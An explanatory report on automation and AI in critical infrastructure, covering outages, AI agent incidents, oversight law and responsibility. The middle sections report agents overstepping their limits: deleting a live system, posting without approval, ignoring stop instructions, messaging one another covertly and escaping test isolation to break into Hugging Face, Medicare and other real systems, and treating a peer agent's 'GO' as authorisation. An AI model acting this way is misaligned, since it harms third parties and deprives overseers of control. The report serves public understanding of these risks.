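*Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), a joint paper by the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC), treats protection systems as automation rather than autonomy because they follow fixed rules. The regulators encourage useful applications of AI but write that "no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component". Without that probability, nobody can put a value on $q$ in the voting calculation. The regulators also warn that several reactors with the same AI could all fail from the same cause. They think AI may be very hard to justify where a failure would have very serious consequences.

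Andreas Bye, a researcher at the Halden nuclear safety project in Norway, also thinks that AI does not seem ready for emergency shutdown. In *AI and Operational Boundaries*, Bye (2026) contrasts AI that answers correctly 94 percent of the time with nuclear control, where acceptable failure rates are around one in a million. Combining several AI channels by voting would not reach that rate. If four independent channels each failed 6 percent of the time, and any two could trigger a shutdown, the system would still miss about 0.08 percent of dangers. Four copies of the same model would probably make many of the same mistakes, so together they could miss close to 6 percent.

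Both the regulators and Bye think AI is safer to use when it is confined. A learned program might control the water level in a tank, for example, while a simple conventional system limits what the program can do and takes over if it fails. The case for the plant's safety would then depend on the conventional system.

None of this is binding. The NRC reviewed its regulations and more than 500 guides in 2024 and found them "generally sufficient" for AI, with some areas to clarify. It kept this position in November 2026 on a web page that now refers to AI as "super intelligence". A critic in Fierce Network's *Unregulated nuclear AI is here* objects that the agency has no regulations designed for AI. Both can be right, because general safety rules apply to any technology. The rules are probably strict enough for shutdown systems, because a company would have to prove that its AI is reliable,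 and nobody yet knows how to measure that. They give less guidance on programs that advise operators, where an error matters only if someone acts on it.

Most of the AI now in plants is advisory in this way. In August 2026, Atomic Canyon and several industry groups released NIVA, an assistant that helps staff search huge numbers of documents, according to Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026). IEEE Spectrum, quoted in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026), reports that nearly all of the 94 American reactors have had the chance to adopt AI this year, and most have done so. Plants also use machine learning to predict when equipment needs maintenance. This is further from the controls, but the three regulators point out that an AI system that cut maintenance too far could cause more shutdowns and strain the protection system.

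There is no public evidence that any commercial plant lets AI control its reactor. *Purdue Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates Remote, Automated Power Control* (Patel, 2026) describes the nearest example, a July 2026 experiment in which engineers at Purdue University adjusted a reactor's power remotely and automatically, the first such test in the United States. According to SlashGear's *The US' First Digital Nuclear Reactor Is Carrying Out 'First-Of-A-Kind Experiments'*, the researchers could use an AI model of the reactor to refine the automatic control, but it is a research reactor and generates no electricity. China's Academy of Sciences has announced a much more ambitious project, an AI system that would control reactors from design to decommissioning. *Can an AI Black Box Be Trusted to Run a Nuclear Reactor?* (Zaremba, 2026) describes it as a plan, so it is little evidence of what Chinese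 plants do now.

American rules are starting to allow more ordinary automation. Under a licensing framework that the NRC completed in March 2026, new plants may change their output automatically in response to outside signals, such as grid demand, if they have suitable safeguards. Older rules do not allow this, according to K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). The framework also lets companies propose their own staffing levels for licensed operators. Stylianos Chatzidakis, one of the Purdue researchers, hopes that staff in one distant control room could eventually monitor several small reactors at once. That would save money, but each operator would know less about any one reactor when something went wrong, and a broken connection could leave nobody able to intervene. Such a plant would need an on-site protection system that works without the connection.

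## Cloud computing and AI agents with operating permissions

Cloud companies already work much as the Purdue researchers hope to run small reactors, with a few people looking after a great many distant machines. Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out computing power from data centres around the world, and they have far too many computers for staff to set up one at a time. Programs make most of the changes instead, and often what they change is other programs:

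- Address updates: the domain name system (DNS) translates a name such as example.com into the numerical address of a machine. Software rewrites these entries as machines come into service or leave it.
- Failover: when some machines stop responding, software sends their traffic to others.
- Mass updates: a company sends new code or settings to thousands or even millions of computers, usually without anyone approving the change on each one.

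In all of these cases, people delegate decisions to computers in advance, and for good reasons. If a person had to approve every new address, customers would keep trying to reach machines that had already failed.

### The Amazon outage of October 2025

Many services at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, depend on a database called DynamoDB. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes how software keeps the database's addresses (DNS entries) up to date. A program called the Planner regularly writes a plan of which machines should receive traffic. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, carry out the plans. The copies work independently so that if one fails, the others can continue.

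Shortly before midnight Pacific time on 19 October, two of the copies got in each other's way:

1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the plan in use, then ran into unusually long delays.
2. Meanwhile the Planner wrote many newer plans, and another Enactor applied one of them.
3. The slow Enactor finally applied its old plan on top of the newer one. Its check was out of date by then.
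4. The other Enactor deleted the old plan as part of a routine clean-up. But that plan was now the live one, so every address for the database in northern Virginia disappeared.

The deletion also left the entries in a state that no Enactor could change, so people had to repair them. The cause was a race condition, the same kind of error that silenced FirstEnergy's alarms in 2003. Having several Enactors protected AWS against the failure of one but also made this collision possible.

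Engineers found the source of the trouble in 50 minutes and restored the addresses after 2 hours and 37 minutes. AWS then needed almost 12 more hours to return to normal, because other automatic systems had fallen behind. For example, each physical server has to keep renewing a lease, a kind of registration, with a program that manages the server. Many leases had run out during the outage. When the database came back, so many servers requested new leases at once that the requests expired before the managing programs could finish them, and then rejoined the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this. Its engineers eventually limited the incoming work and restarted the managing programs in batches.

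Later that morning, a program that checks the health of machines began testing new ones before their network settings had arrived. It repeatedly took working machines out of service and put them back. Engineers switched off part of the automatic failover at 9:36 a.m., which solved the problem.

heise online's *AWS Outage* (2025) reports that the messaging service Signal was also out of action for hours. AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the race condition. It also promised to limit how much capacity an automatic failover can remove. AWS's staff were on the loop throughout and could override the software, but the addresses had gone before anyone could have noticed a problem.

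### One bad update and one bad failover

CrowdStrike, an American security company, had caused a larger failure the year before. Its software runs deep inside Windows to detect attacks and receives frequent updates about what to look for. The company sent out one of these routine updates at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). The program that checked the update and the program that read it were built for different inputs, and nobody had run a test that would have revealed the mismatch, according to SecurityWeek. More than 8 million Windows computers crashed, and kept crashing each time they restarted (TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*).

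CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. That protected computers that had not yet received it, but staff had to repair many of the others by hand, because a computer that keeps crashing may not stay on long enough to download a correction. About 99 percent of the company's Windows sensors were back online ten days later, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024). CrowdStrike had sent the same error to millions of machines at once, unlike Knight Capital, where a technician had missed one server out of eight.

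A common remedy is to release updates in stages, so that an error appears on a few machines first. Microsoft did this in July 2026 with a fix for the servers that connect users to Microsoft 365. The fix spread over several weeks and caused no trouble for more than three months. But it contained a defect that appeared only under heavy load, especially on newer machines, and Microsoft had mostly tested older ones, according to ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026).

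On 12 November an automatic system moved traffic from Teams, Microsoft's meeting software, onto the servers that also handled email. About 14 percent of those servers' capacity was already out of service for another reason. Microsoft said this shortage would have been harmless on its own. That is possible if, for example, the servers normally run at 80 percent of capacity. Losing 14 percent of them would raise the load on the rest to 93 percent, and adding 10 percent more traffic with every server working would raise it to 88 percent. Both together would raise it to 102 percent, and servers would start to fail. Failover would then send their traffic to the remaining servers, making those fail sooner.

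At the worst point of Microsoft's global outage, more than 80 percent of the servers in North America had stopped responding, according to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026). Email was down for nearly 24 hours, and some British hospitals cancelled operations (IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026)). Microsoft ruled out both a cyberattack and AI as the cause.

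### Agents with an engineer's permissions

Companies also let AI agents make changes to live systems. Like an employee, an agent can have an account and a set of permissions. Those permissions may not match what people meant the agent to do, and a capable agent may be able to bypass them.

The authority given to AI systems varies widely. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, uses language models to sort its security alerts and refers the serious ones to a person (Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026)). Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, can change running systems. Amazon says that by default Kiro asks for authorisation before taking any action, but engineers can let it continue without asking.

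In December 2025 AWS engineers let the AI coding tool Kiro change a system that shows customers what they are spending. According to four people who spoke to the Financial Times, the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the system was down for 13 hours. In a reply quoted in The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, Amazon blamed "user error - specifically misconfigured access controls - not AI". Amazon said the engineer had broader permissions than expected, and the outage affected one service in one of its two regions in mainland China.

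The Financial Times also reported that AWS gave such tools the same permissions as the engineers who used them, and that the engineers didn't need a second person's approval. Amazon now requires that approval for changes to live systems. Both the settings and the agent's choice contributed to the outage. A person with the same permissions could have deleted the same system, but would probably have hesitated before deleting something customers were using, so the permissions were more dangerous when given to an agent.

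Staff described a second outage involving another Amazon tool, Q Developer. Amazon said this outage had not affected a customer-facing service. Jacobs's *Amazon says AWS AI tools were involved in two outages* quotes a senior AWS employee who called the two outages "small but entirely foreseeable". They were small compared with the October outage, which ordinary automation caused.

In March 2026, a Meta employee asked an in-house agent to analyse a colleague's technical question. The agent posted its answer on an internal forum without the employee's approval. Someone followed the advice, which was wrong, and for almost two hours engineers had access to company and user data that they weren't allowed to see. Meta said the agent "took no action aside from providing a response", according to Futurism's *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta*. This is mostly fair, because a person changed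 the access settings, but the unapproved post was also an action.

The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), a cybersecurity agency, advises organisations to set explicit limits on what agents may plan and do, and to keep a way of halting them. Telling an agent to stop does not always work. Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, gave an experimental agent control of her computer, and it nearly emptied her inbox despite her instructions to stop. A stop mechanism independent of the agent would cut off its access even if it ignored instructions.

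### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking an OpenAI test of how well several models could exploit flaws in software. Staff ran the models on 898 problems, called ExploitGym, without the usual safeguards against dangerous requests. According to OpenAI (2026), the agents had permission to attack the practice software and to install programs through an internal server. They did not have permission to use the internet and were supposed to work separately.

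The agents left one another messages on the internal server, used it to reach the internet, and broke into Hugging Face on 11 July to look for answers to the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces much of this to problems that may have been impossible. None of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 problems, and these made up 93 percent of the problems the agents discussed in their messages. The agents rarely gave up, and some tried riskier methods the longer they worked.

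In one exchange, an agent wrote that it should not harm real systems, and it paused. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as authorisation and continued. Nobody at OpenAI had authorised the attack, and the second agent had no authority to approve it. Some other agents declined to take part.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, with the help of its AI alerts. It closed the route the agents had used, rebuilt the affected machines and cancelled the exposed passwords and keys. When it announced the attack on 16 July, it did not know whose agents were responsible. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to begin shutting down the tests. OpenAI learned of its role a day later, when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and found that Hugging Face already had (Willison 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

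OpenAI could have acted much earlier. In late May, more than seven weeks before the tests stopped, one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission. In early July the agents' activity crashed the internal server. The security team rebuilt it and let testing resume, but the people in charge of the response did not know how significant the messages were. By 8 July agents had found new ways to communicate and reach the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises this as a failure to act on several warnings.

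Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, also investigated. OpenAI asked them to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). The public therefore knows about the warnings in May mainly from OpenAI, although its account does not make the company look good.

OpenAI paused some training, locked away the model mainly responsible and tightened the isolation of its tests. It now uses software to monitor the written reasoning of its more capable models whenever they use tools in training or tests. It says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. After the most serious alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The rule is sensible because staff no longer have to understand a problem before they stop it. Thirty minutes is still a long time for agents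 that work this fast, and OpenAI eventually wants severe alerts to shut them down automatically.

### Anthropic's three incidents

The news from OpenAI led Anthropic to check 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations.

Anthropic had authorised its models to break into fictional companies and find a hidden piece of text. The models were told that they had no internet access, but their instructions did not limit where they could look. In fact, a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the tests, had left the machines connected to the internet, so these agents, unlike OpenAI's, had no barrier to break through.

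Three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Opus 4.7, the oldest, acknowledged in its written reasoning that it had reached a real company, and continued.
- Mythos 5 wrote that publishing a piece of harmful software would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then concluded that it was in a simulation and published it.
- An unnamed research model concluded that its target was real and stopped by itself, though only after it had broken in.

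The harmful software ran on 15 real systems in about an hour before the public site where Mythos 5 had published it automatically removed it. This safeguard was independent of Anthropic and worked without anyone there knowing there was a problem. The other incidents, the earliest of which dated from April, had no such safeguard. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, halted all its cybersecurity tests the same day and told the organisations on 27 July. The two it managed to reach had noticed nothing.

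Anthropic has since promised closer monitoring of its tests and stricter checks on suppliers. It considers the incidents more an operational failure than a failure of the models' values. That description fits the research model reasonably well, but it fits Opus 4.7 less well because that model carried on after recognising that the system was real. The company also thinks the differences may mean that newer models behave better, but admits that three incidents in different tests can't establish this.

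About 1 run in 23,500 ended in a break-in. If every run had the same chance of a break-in, a tester who watched 1,000 of them would have had a 96 percent chance of seeing none.

### The Medicare portal

In the third case, in June 2026, OpenAI gave an internal agent a question about public spending on skin medicines in the Australian state of Victoria, according to Dinheiro Vivo's *OpenAI reconhece erros na resposta à infiltração no sistema de saúde australiano*. After failing to get the data it was looking for from one agency, the agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, where it read internal files and saved one of its own. OpenAI said it had found no sign that the agent had seen patients' records.

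Nobody appears to have stopped the agent or noticed it at the time. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the delays from documents released in parliament:

| Date (Australian time) | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI records the break-in after reviewing old test and training runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public address for security tips |
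| 11 September | Staff at Services Australia, which runs Medicare, find the email |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office has learned of it, nine days after the email |

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October. He agreed that Australia might never have discovered the break-in without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. By then the company had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents with its agents.

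OpenAI now monitors models in real time during training, and an alarm sounds if one misuses the internet. Kwon said this let the company tell the government of New South Wales about another break-in within 48 hours (KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*). That is far better than 83 days, but an agent had still broken into another government system after the company knew about the problem. OpenAI is still reviewing tests dating back to November 2025 (The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026)). The Australian government has set up a task force and is reviewing its own computer security.

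### The argument that AI adds nothing new

Some people respond to such cases by pointing out that computers have run almost everything for decades. The outages support this point, since software following fixed rules caused the AWS outage, and the CrowdStrike crash and Microsoft outage happened without an AI agent. All three did far more damage than Kiro did. Speed isn't new either, since trading programs were making thousands of trades in seconds by 2010.

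Software also entered other people's systems without permission long before AI agents existed. In 1988 a student released the Morris worm, a program that copied itself onto thousands of computers, and lost control of it. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that the Hugging Face attack was new in its speed and autonomy, "not the moves it makes". Anthropic's models used basic methods, and Kwon called the Medicare break-in "not super-sophisticated". Familiar precautions, such as narrow permissions and short-lived passwords, would help against agents as they do against human intruders.

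Fixed rules act within a defined range, while agents choose their own steps. It is also usually argued that engineers can test fixed rules, but testing can miss serious faults. Nobody at AWS had foreseen how two Enactors could collide, and Microsoft's defect survived both testing and three months of normal use. Still, the range of actions was narrow. An Enactor could write a wrong address, with serious consequences, but it could not choose to search another company's database for a better one. The Morris worm could use only the methods its author had given it.

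What an agent can do depends on its skill as well as its permissions. OpenAI's staff could not have listed beforehand everything an agent might do to answer a question about skin medicines, and few would have thought of breaking into a government website. Fixing a problem with agents also differs from fixing ordinary software. AWS could identify the exact sequence of events that had caused its outage and prevent it from recurring, but when OpenAI closed the routes its agents had used in June, the agents found others within days.

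| Case | What chose the harmful step | Whether people had allowed that step | How long it lasted or went unnoticed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AWS, 2025 | Fixed rules | Yes, in advance | 2 hours 37 minutes for the first fault |
| Microsoft, 2026 | Fixed rules | Yes, in advance | Nearly 24 hours |
| Kiro, 2025 | An agent | The settings allowed it, by mistake | 13 hours |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | Many agents | No | 8 days before OpenAI began to stop the tests |
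| Anthropic, 2026 | Agents | No, but nothing blocked it | About three months for the earliest |
| Medicare, 2026 | An agent | No | Up to 54 days before OpenAI recorded it |

As the last column shows, customers notice an outage at once because something they need stops working. The break-ins left everything running, so the agents' operators found them only when they looked or when an alarm sounded. Security staff are used to intruders who stay hidden for months, but companies have less experience searching for them among their own tools.

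So the argument that AI changes nothing is fairly convincing for the outages so far, but not for the break-ins. The evidence from the break-ins is limited, though, because the agents in all three cases were in tests or training without the safeguards that customers get. OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT could reduce its models' tendency to compromise systems in ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. An ordinary office agent is probably much less likely to break into anything, but many more of them are in use.

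AI can also cause trouble without having any authority over a system. Officials linked outages in November 2026 at several American banks and the National Security Agency to rushed repairs of flaws that AI had found (Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*). In October, Bank of America disclosed that it had hired 1,000 contractors to help fix flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed. One congressional official said that organisations were installing "more than the system was designed for" (Tangermann (2026), in *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI*). That article's headline overstates AI's role, because people approved and installed the repairs. AI also had no known part in the halt to American flights on 13 November, which began when a contractor was replacing old telephone lines (Berger and Rose (2026), in *FAA blames Friday's ground stop on 'equipment issue' during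 telecoms network upgrade*).

If each repair has a chance $p$ of causing an outage, and the repairs are independent, the chance that $n$ of them cause at least one is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If $p$ is 0.1 percent, the risk is about 10 percent for 100 repairs and about 63 percent for 1,000. $p$ would rise if hurried staff tested each repair less carefully. Leaving the flaws unrepaired is also dangerous, because attackers can use AI to find them too. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance, an American non-profit group, expects the number of repairs to peak and then fall as organisations fix the underlying problems.

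## Human oversight rules and legal responsibility

Rules for automated decisions usually put a person in charge of them. Several other kinds of rule are available, and every kind has failed in at least one of the cases described so far.

| Kind of rule | What it needs | How it has failed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reserve the decision to a person | Time, evidence from another source and the freedom to refuse | Officers reportedly approved Lavender's targets in about 20 seconds |
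| Limit what the system may do | A limit on the right action, enforced by something outside the system | Knight Capital's $2 million limit did not block any orders |
| Require an independent stop | A measurement that reveals the harm, and a state in which stopping is safe | Load shedding in Spain responded to the frequency when the trouble was voltage |
| Certify before use | Tests that resemble real use, and a product that stays the same | American regulators certified the 737 MAX with software that relied on one sensor |
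| Report incidents | Somebody who notices, and somebody who can act on the report | OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare break-in 83 days later |

Requiring a person to make the decision is the easiest of these rules to write and the hardest to check, because an approval looks the same in the records whether or not the person studied the case. A limit on what the system can do is more dependable if engineers know which action is dangerous, since it works even when nobody has noticed a fault. It is less dependable for AI agents, which may find a harmful action that nobody thought to forbid. An independent mechanism for stopping the system has a similar weakness, because someone has to choose in advance what triggers it.

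Certification goes out of date when software changes. A regulator that approved CrowdStrike's software in June 2024 would not have seen the update that crashed millions of computers in July. Incident reports can reveal such changes, but only after the first accident, and people are reluctant to report their own mistakes. American aviation has addressed that reluctance since the 1970s by letting pilots report to NASA in confidence, with protection from some penalties.

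### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, combines all these kinds of rule. Its main duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk. In critical infrastructure, these are AI systems meant as safety components in managing road traffic or important digital infrastructure, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. The Act's stated reason is that their failure may endanger life and health "at large scale" (*Recital 55*, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya).

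The category is narrower than it sounds. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a system must meet several conditions at once under the Commission's draft guidelines. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* gives examples on both sides of the line:

| High-risk | Not high-risk |
| --- | --- |
| Software that adjusts traffic lights to the traffic | Software that analyses traffic but changes nothing directly |
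| An AI pressure sensor for drinking water | A tool that predicts when a gas pipeline needs maintenance |
| Software that detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions on stability or shutdown | Software that warns a grid control room of a likely outage |

The two grid examples are hard to tell apart. The Commission leaves out the warning software because it is one precaution among several and a wrong warning does not cause an outage. That reasoning covers false alarms but not missed ones. FirstEnergy's silent alarms didn't cause an outage by themselves in 2003 either, so an AI version of that software might also be exempt from the high-risk duties.

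The Act also does not cover most software that only follows rules written by people, because its definition of AI requires a system to infer how to produce its outputs. It probably would not cover the relays that disconnected Spanish power plants or the Amazon programs that deleted a database's addresses.

The human oversight duty is in the European Commission's *Article 14*, which requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

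- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- stop the system so that it comes to a halt in a safe state.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't require anyone to approve each action, so a person on the loop, who monitors the system and can step in, can be enough. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces from a distance. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though police and border forces can be exempt. The duty to provide a safe halt is easier to meet for a traffic-light controller, which can fall back on a fixed schedule, than for software that keeps a power grid in balance.

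Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) examine the EU AI Act's unusual step of naming automation bias in a law. The Act requires providers to enable overseers to be aware of the bias, which is easier than preventing it, but even awareness is difficult to prove. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that there are still no clear standards for judging when oversight is "effective" or when an overseer has recognised her own bias.

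The Act excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A European army could therefore use a system like Lavender or Maven without complying with Article 14, although the laws of war would still apply.

Even civilian operators don't have to comply yet. The high-risk duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force on 27 July delayed them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules*. Duties for the listed uses, which include critical infrastructure according to National Law Review, now begin on 2 December 2027. Duties for AI covered by existing product safety laws, such as the rules on machinery, begin on 2 August 2028. Both dates come from *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS.

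### Rules outside Europe

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, is the closest equivalent. It covers "high-impact" AI in energy, drinking water and nuclear facilities, among other areas, and requires human supervision. It too exempts systems used only for defence or national security.

Other governments regulate particular decisions. Canada's directive for federal agencies requires that, where the likely impact is high, "the final decision must be made by a human" (quoted in Green, 2021, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*). Washington State requires "meaningful human review" of important government decisions that rely on facial recognition. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved, which makes it harder to avoid the rules by having someone approve every decision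 without reviewing it. California relies more on reporting. Since January 2026, developers of the largest AI models have had to report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days.

### Whether people can do what the rules require

Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, argues that rules like Canada's can do harm. He examined 41 documents on human oversight, including laws, proposals and guidelines. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machines, 14 require human discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful".

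His first objection is that people can't provide the oversight these rules require. A ban on solely automated decisions is easy to satisfy by adding someone who approves everything. People with real discretion often use it badly. Police in London judged facial recognition matches to be correct at three times the true rate. American judges have often overridden recommendations to release defendants before trial, which raised the number in jail. Explaining the software's output doesn't reliably help, because explanations can make people trust wrong recommendations more.

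The second objection is that a person's presence makes a bad system look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis*, Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consider COMPAS, software that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, if they also used their own discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green calls this reasoning circular because the software can improve sentences only by changing some of them.

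The strength of the first objection depends partly on which errors matter. Suppose a program makes 100 recommendations, of which 10 are wrong, and a reviewer judges each one correctly 80 percent of the time. She refuses 8 of the wrong recommendations and 18 of the right ones. Total mistakes rise from 10 to 20, because she is less accurate than the program, but wrong approvals fall from 10 to 2. Her review is worthwhile if a wrong approval does more than 2.25 times (18/8) as much harm as a wrong refusal, which is easily true of an air strike on a home.

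Automation bias weakens this reply. A reviewer who did no better than the inexperienced radiologists described earlier would still refuse 18 correct recommendations but catch only 2 wrong ones. Her review would be worthwhile only if a wrong approval did more than nine times as much harm as a wrong refusal. Green mentions that making people record their own judgement before they see the computer's is a promising way to narrow the difference.

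Evidence since his survey is mixed on whether people trust computers too much. The Dutch civil servants described earlier did not trust an algorithm more than a human expert. That doesn't show that the oversight rules work, because a reviewer who ignores good advice also oversees the system poorly. It suggests that an agency should test its own reviewers instead of assuming a fixed error rate.

The second objection is harder to prove, since it requires knowing whether agencies would have bought the software without the reassurance of a human reviewer. But his remedy would be useful either way. An agency would have to justify the algorithm in writing, provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, and get public approval before using it. The AI Act is weaker on this point because providers of most infrastructure systems will assess their own compliance. Public approval would be difficult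 for secret military software, though an army could still test its reviewers.

### The nearest person takes the blame

Oversight rules also affect who gets the blame after an accident. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The operator, as the nearest person, takes the blame, which protects the technology and its makers. After the Three Mile Island accident, newspapers blamed the operators, even though the plant's instruments had misled them.

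Her other main example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the tubes that measured the plane's speed, so the autopilot disconnected and the flight computers stopped preventing a stall. One pilot pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it. At one point the nose was so high that the computer treated the sensor readings as invalid and silenced the stall warning. Whenever the pilots began to correct the error, the readings became valid and the warning returned, which suggested they were making things worse.

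The pilots made the fatal mistake, as the French investigators said, but the investigators also criticised the training and the design. Many American news reports mentioned these criticisms only briefly. Airbus already knew that the tubes could freeze and had begun to replace them, but had not yet done so on this plane.

Certification made it easier to blame the pilots. As Elish describes the American standards, an autopilot works correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. The test covers only the software, not how the pilot and software work together. If the autopilot gives the required time and the handover still goes badly, the software has met the standard, which leaves only the pilot to blame.

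In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The software had failed to recognise her, and Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault. Prosecutors later declined to charge the company. The safety driver, the only person charged, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She was partly to blame, since investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, but Uber had given her the job of monitoring an automated system, which people do poorly.

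Operators are not always blamed when an automated system fails. The Therac-25, a radiation machine of the 1980s, gave patients massive overdoses while its display indicated that it had delivered no dose. The press blamed the software, which Elish thinks was partly because the accidents became public only after investigators had found the fault. The 737 MAX is a partial exception to the pattern she describes, in which operators take the blame. Boeing agreed in 2021 to pay $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge. Prosecutors charged only one person, a Boeing technical pilot, and a jury acquitted him.

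### The responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that nobody may be responsible when a learning machine causes harm. To be responsible for a harm, a person needs some control over it and some ability to foresee it. If a machine learns its behaviour from data, its operator and programmers may have neither. The machine can't be responsible in their place, because punishing it would be pointless. *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS* (Oimann, 2022) maps the debate that followed about autonomous weapons.

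One reply is that commanders have enough control because they choose whether to use the weapon at all. Someone who releases a drone she cannot predict takes a foreseeable risk, even if she cannot foresee which house it will hit. The same applies to a company that sells a system it knows sometimes fails unpredictably. This argument is convincing when people know about the risk, as they usually do, but less so when careful testing revealed nothing wrong.

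In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener thinks there are too many responsible people rather than too few. He uses an old example of a lorry driver who, through no fault of his own, runs over a child. Nobody should blame the driver, but it would be callous of him to say that the death had nothing to do with him. The driver owes the parents an explanation because he caused a harm that drivers have a duty to guard against. On this view, the designers, testers and users of a self-driving lorry could all owe one too. The practical difficulty is that each of them can point to the others. Many victims also want more than an explanation, so someone who wants blame or punishment may still see a gap in responsibility.

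*Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) argues that responsibility gaps are sometimes welcome, because some decisions are tragic whatever anyone chooses. A machine that allocated the last hospital bed could spare a doctor lasting guilt. The argument does not extend to errors like the one in Minab, where someone could have checked a map.

### Tracking and tracing

"Meaningful human control" is meant to prevent responsibility gaps, but the phrase is vague. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, propose two conditions for such control, neither of which requires a person in the loop.

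The first condition, tracking, requires the system to respond to the human reasons that matter morally and to the facts that bear on them. One example of failure is software that told wolves from huskies by looking for snow in the background. It classified the pictures correctly, but would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. A targeting program could fail in the same way if it recognised militants by how often they changed phones. A good record isn't enough to meet the condition, which also depends on what the system would do if the facts were different.

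The second condition, tracing, is that at least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand what it can do and accept that others may hold her to account for its effects. Responsibility can trace back to someone else or to an earlier time, as it does for a drunk driver who couldn't judge the road but had chosen to drink. Operators have a duty to check beforehand that a system will let them do their job properly, and designers have a duty to make that check possible.

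This account explains why a person who presses a button whenever a light comes on has no meaningful control, while an engineer who sets a reactor's shutdown limits may still have it years later. It is weakest on whose reasons count. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* describes the tracking condition as ambiguous, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people can disagree about which reasons are relevant. They also accept that a system under meaningful human control may serve bad goals.

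### A wrong approval in 20 seconds

Suppose that in 2028 a program in a European grid control room recommends disconnecting a district to protect an overloaded line. The operator, whose employer expects an answer within 30 seconds, approves after 20 seconds. Her screen shows a confidence score but not the age of the data. The program had used an hour-old reading, and the line was not overloaded. A patient whose breathing machine loses power dies. The manufacturer knew from tests that old readings cause such errors, and mentioned this in a footnote in the manual.

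| View | Who answers |
| --- | --- |
| A simple rule that a person must decide | The operator, because she could have refused |
| Green | The managers and officials who adopted the program without evidence that anyone could check it in the time allowed |
| Elish | The operator will probably take the blame, although the employer and the manufacturer had more control |
| Responsibility gap | Possibly nobody if the error had been unforeseeable, but the manufacturer foresaw this one |
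| Kiener | The operator, her managers and the manufacturer all owe the family an explanation, whether or not they are to blame |
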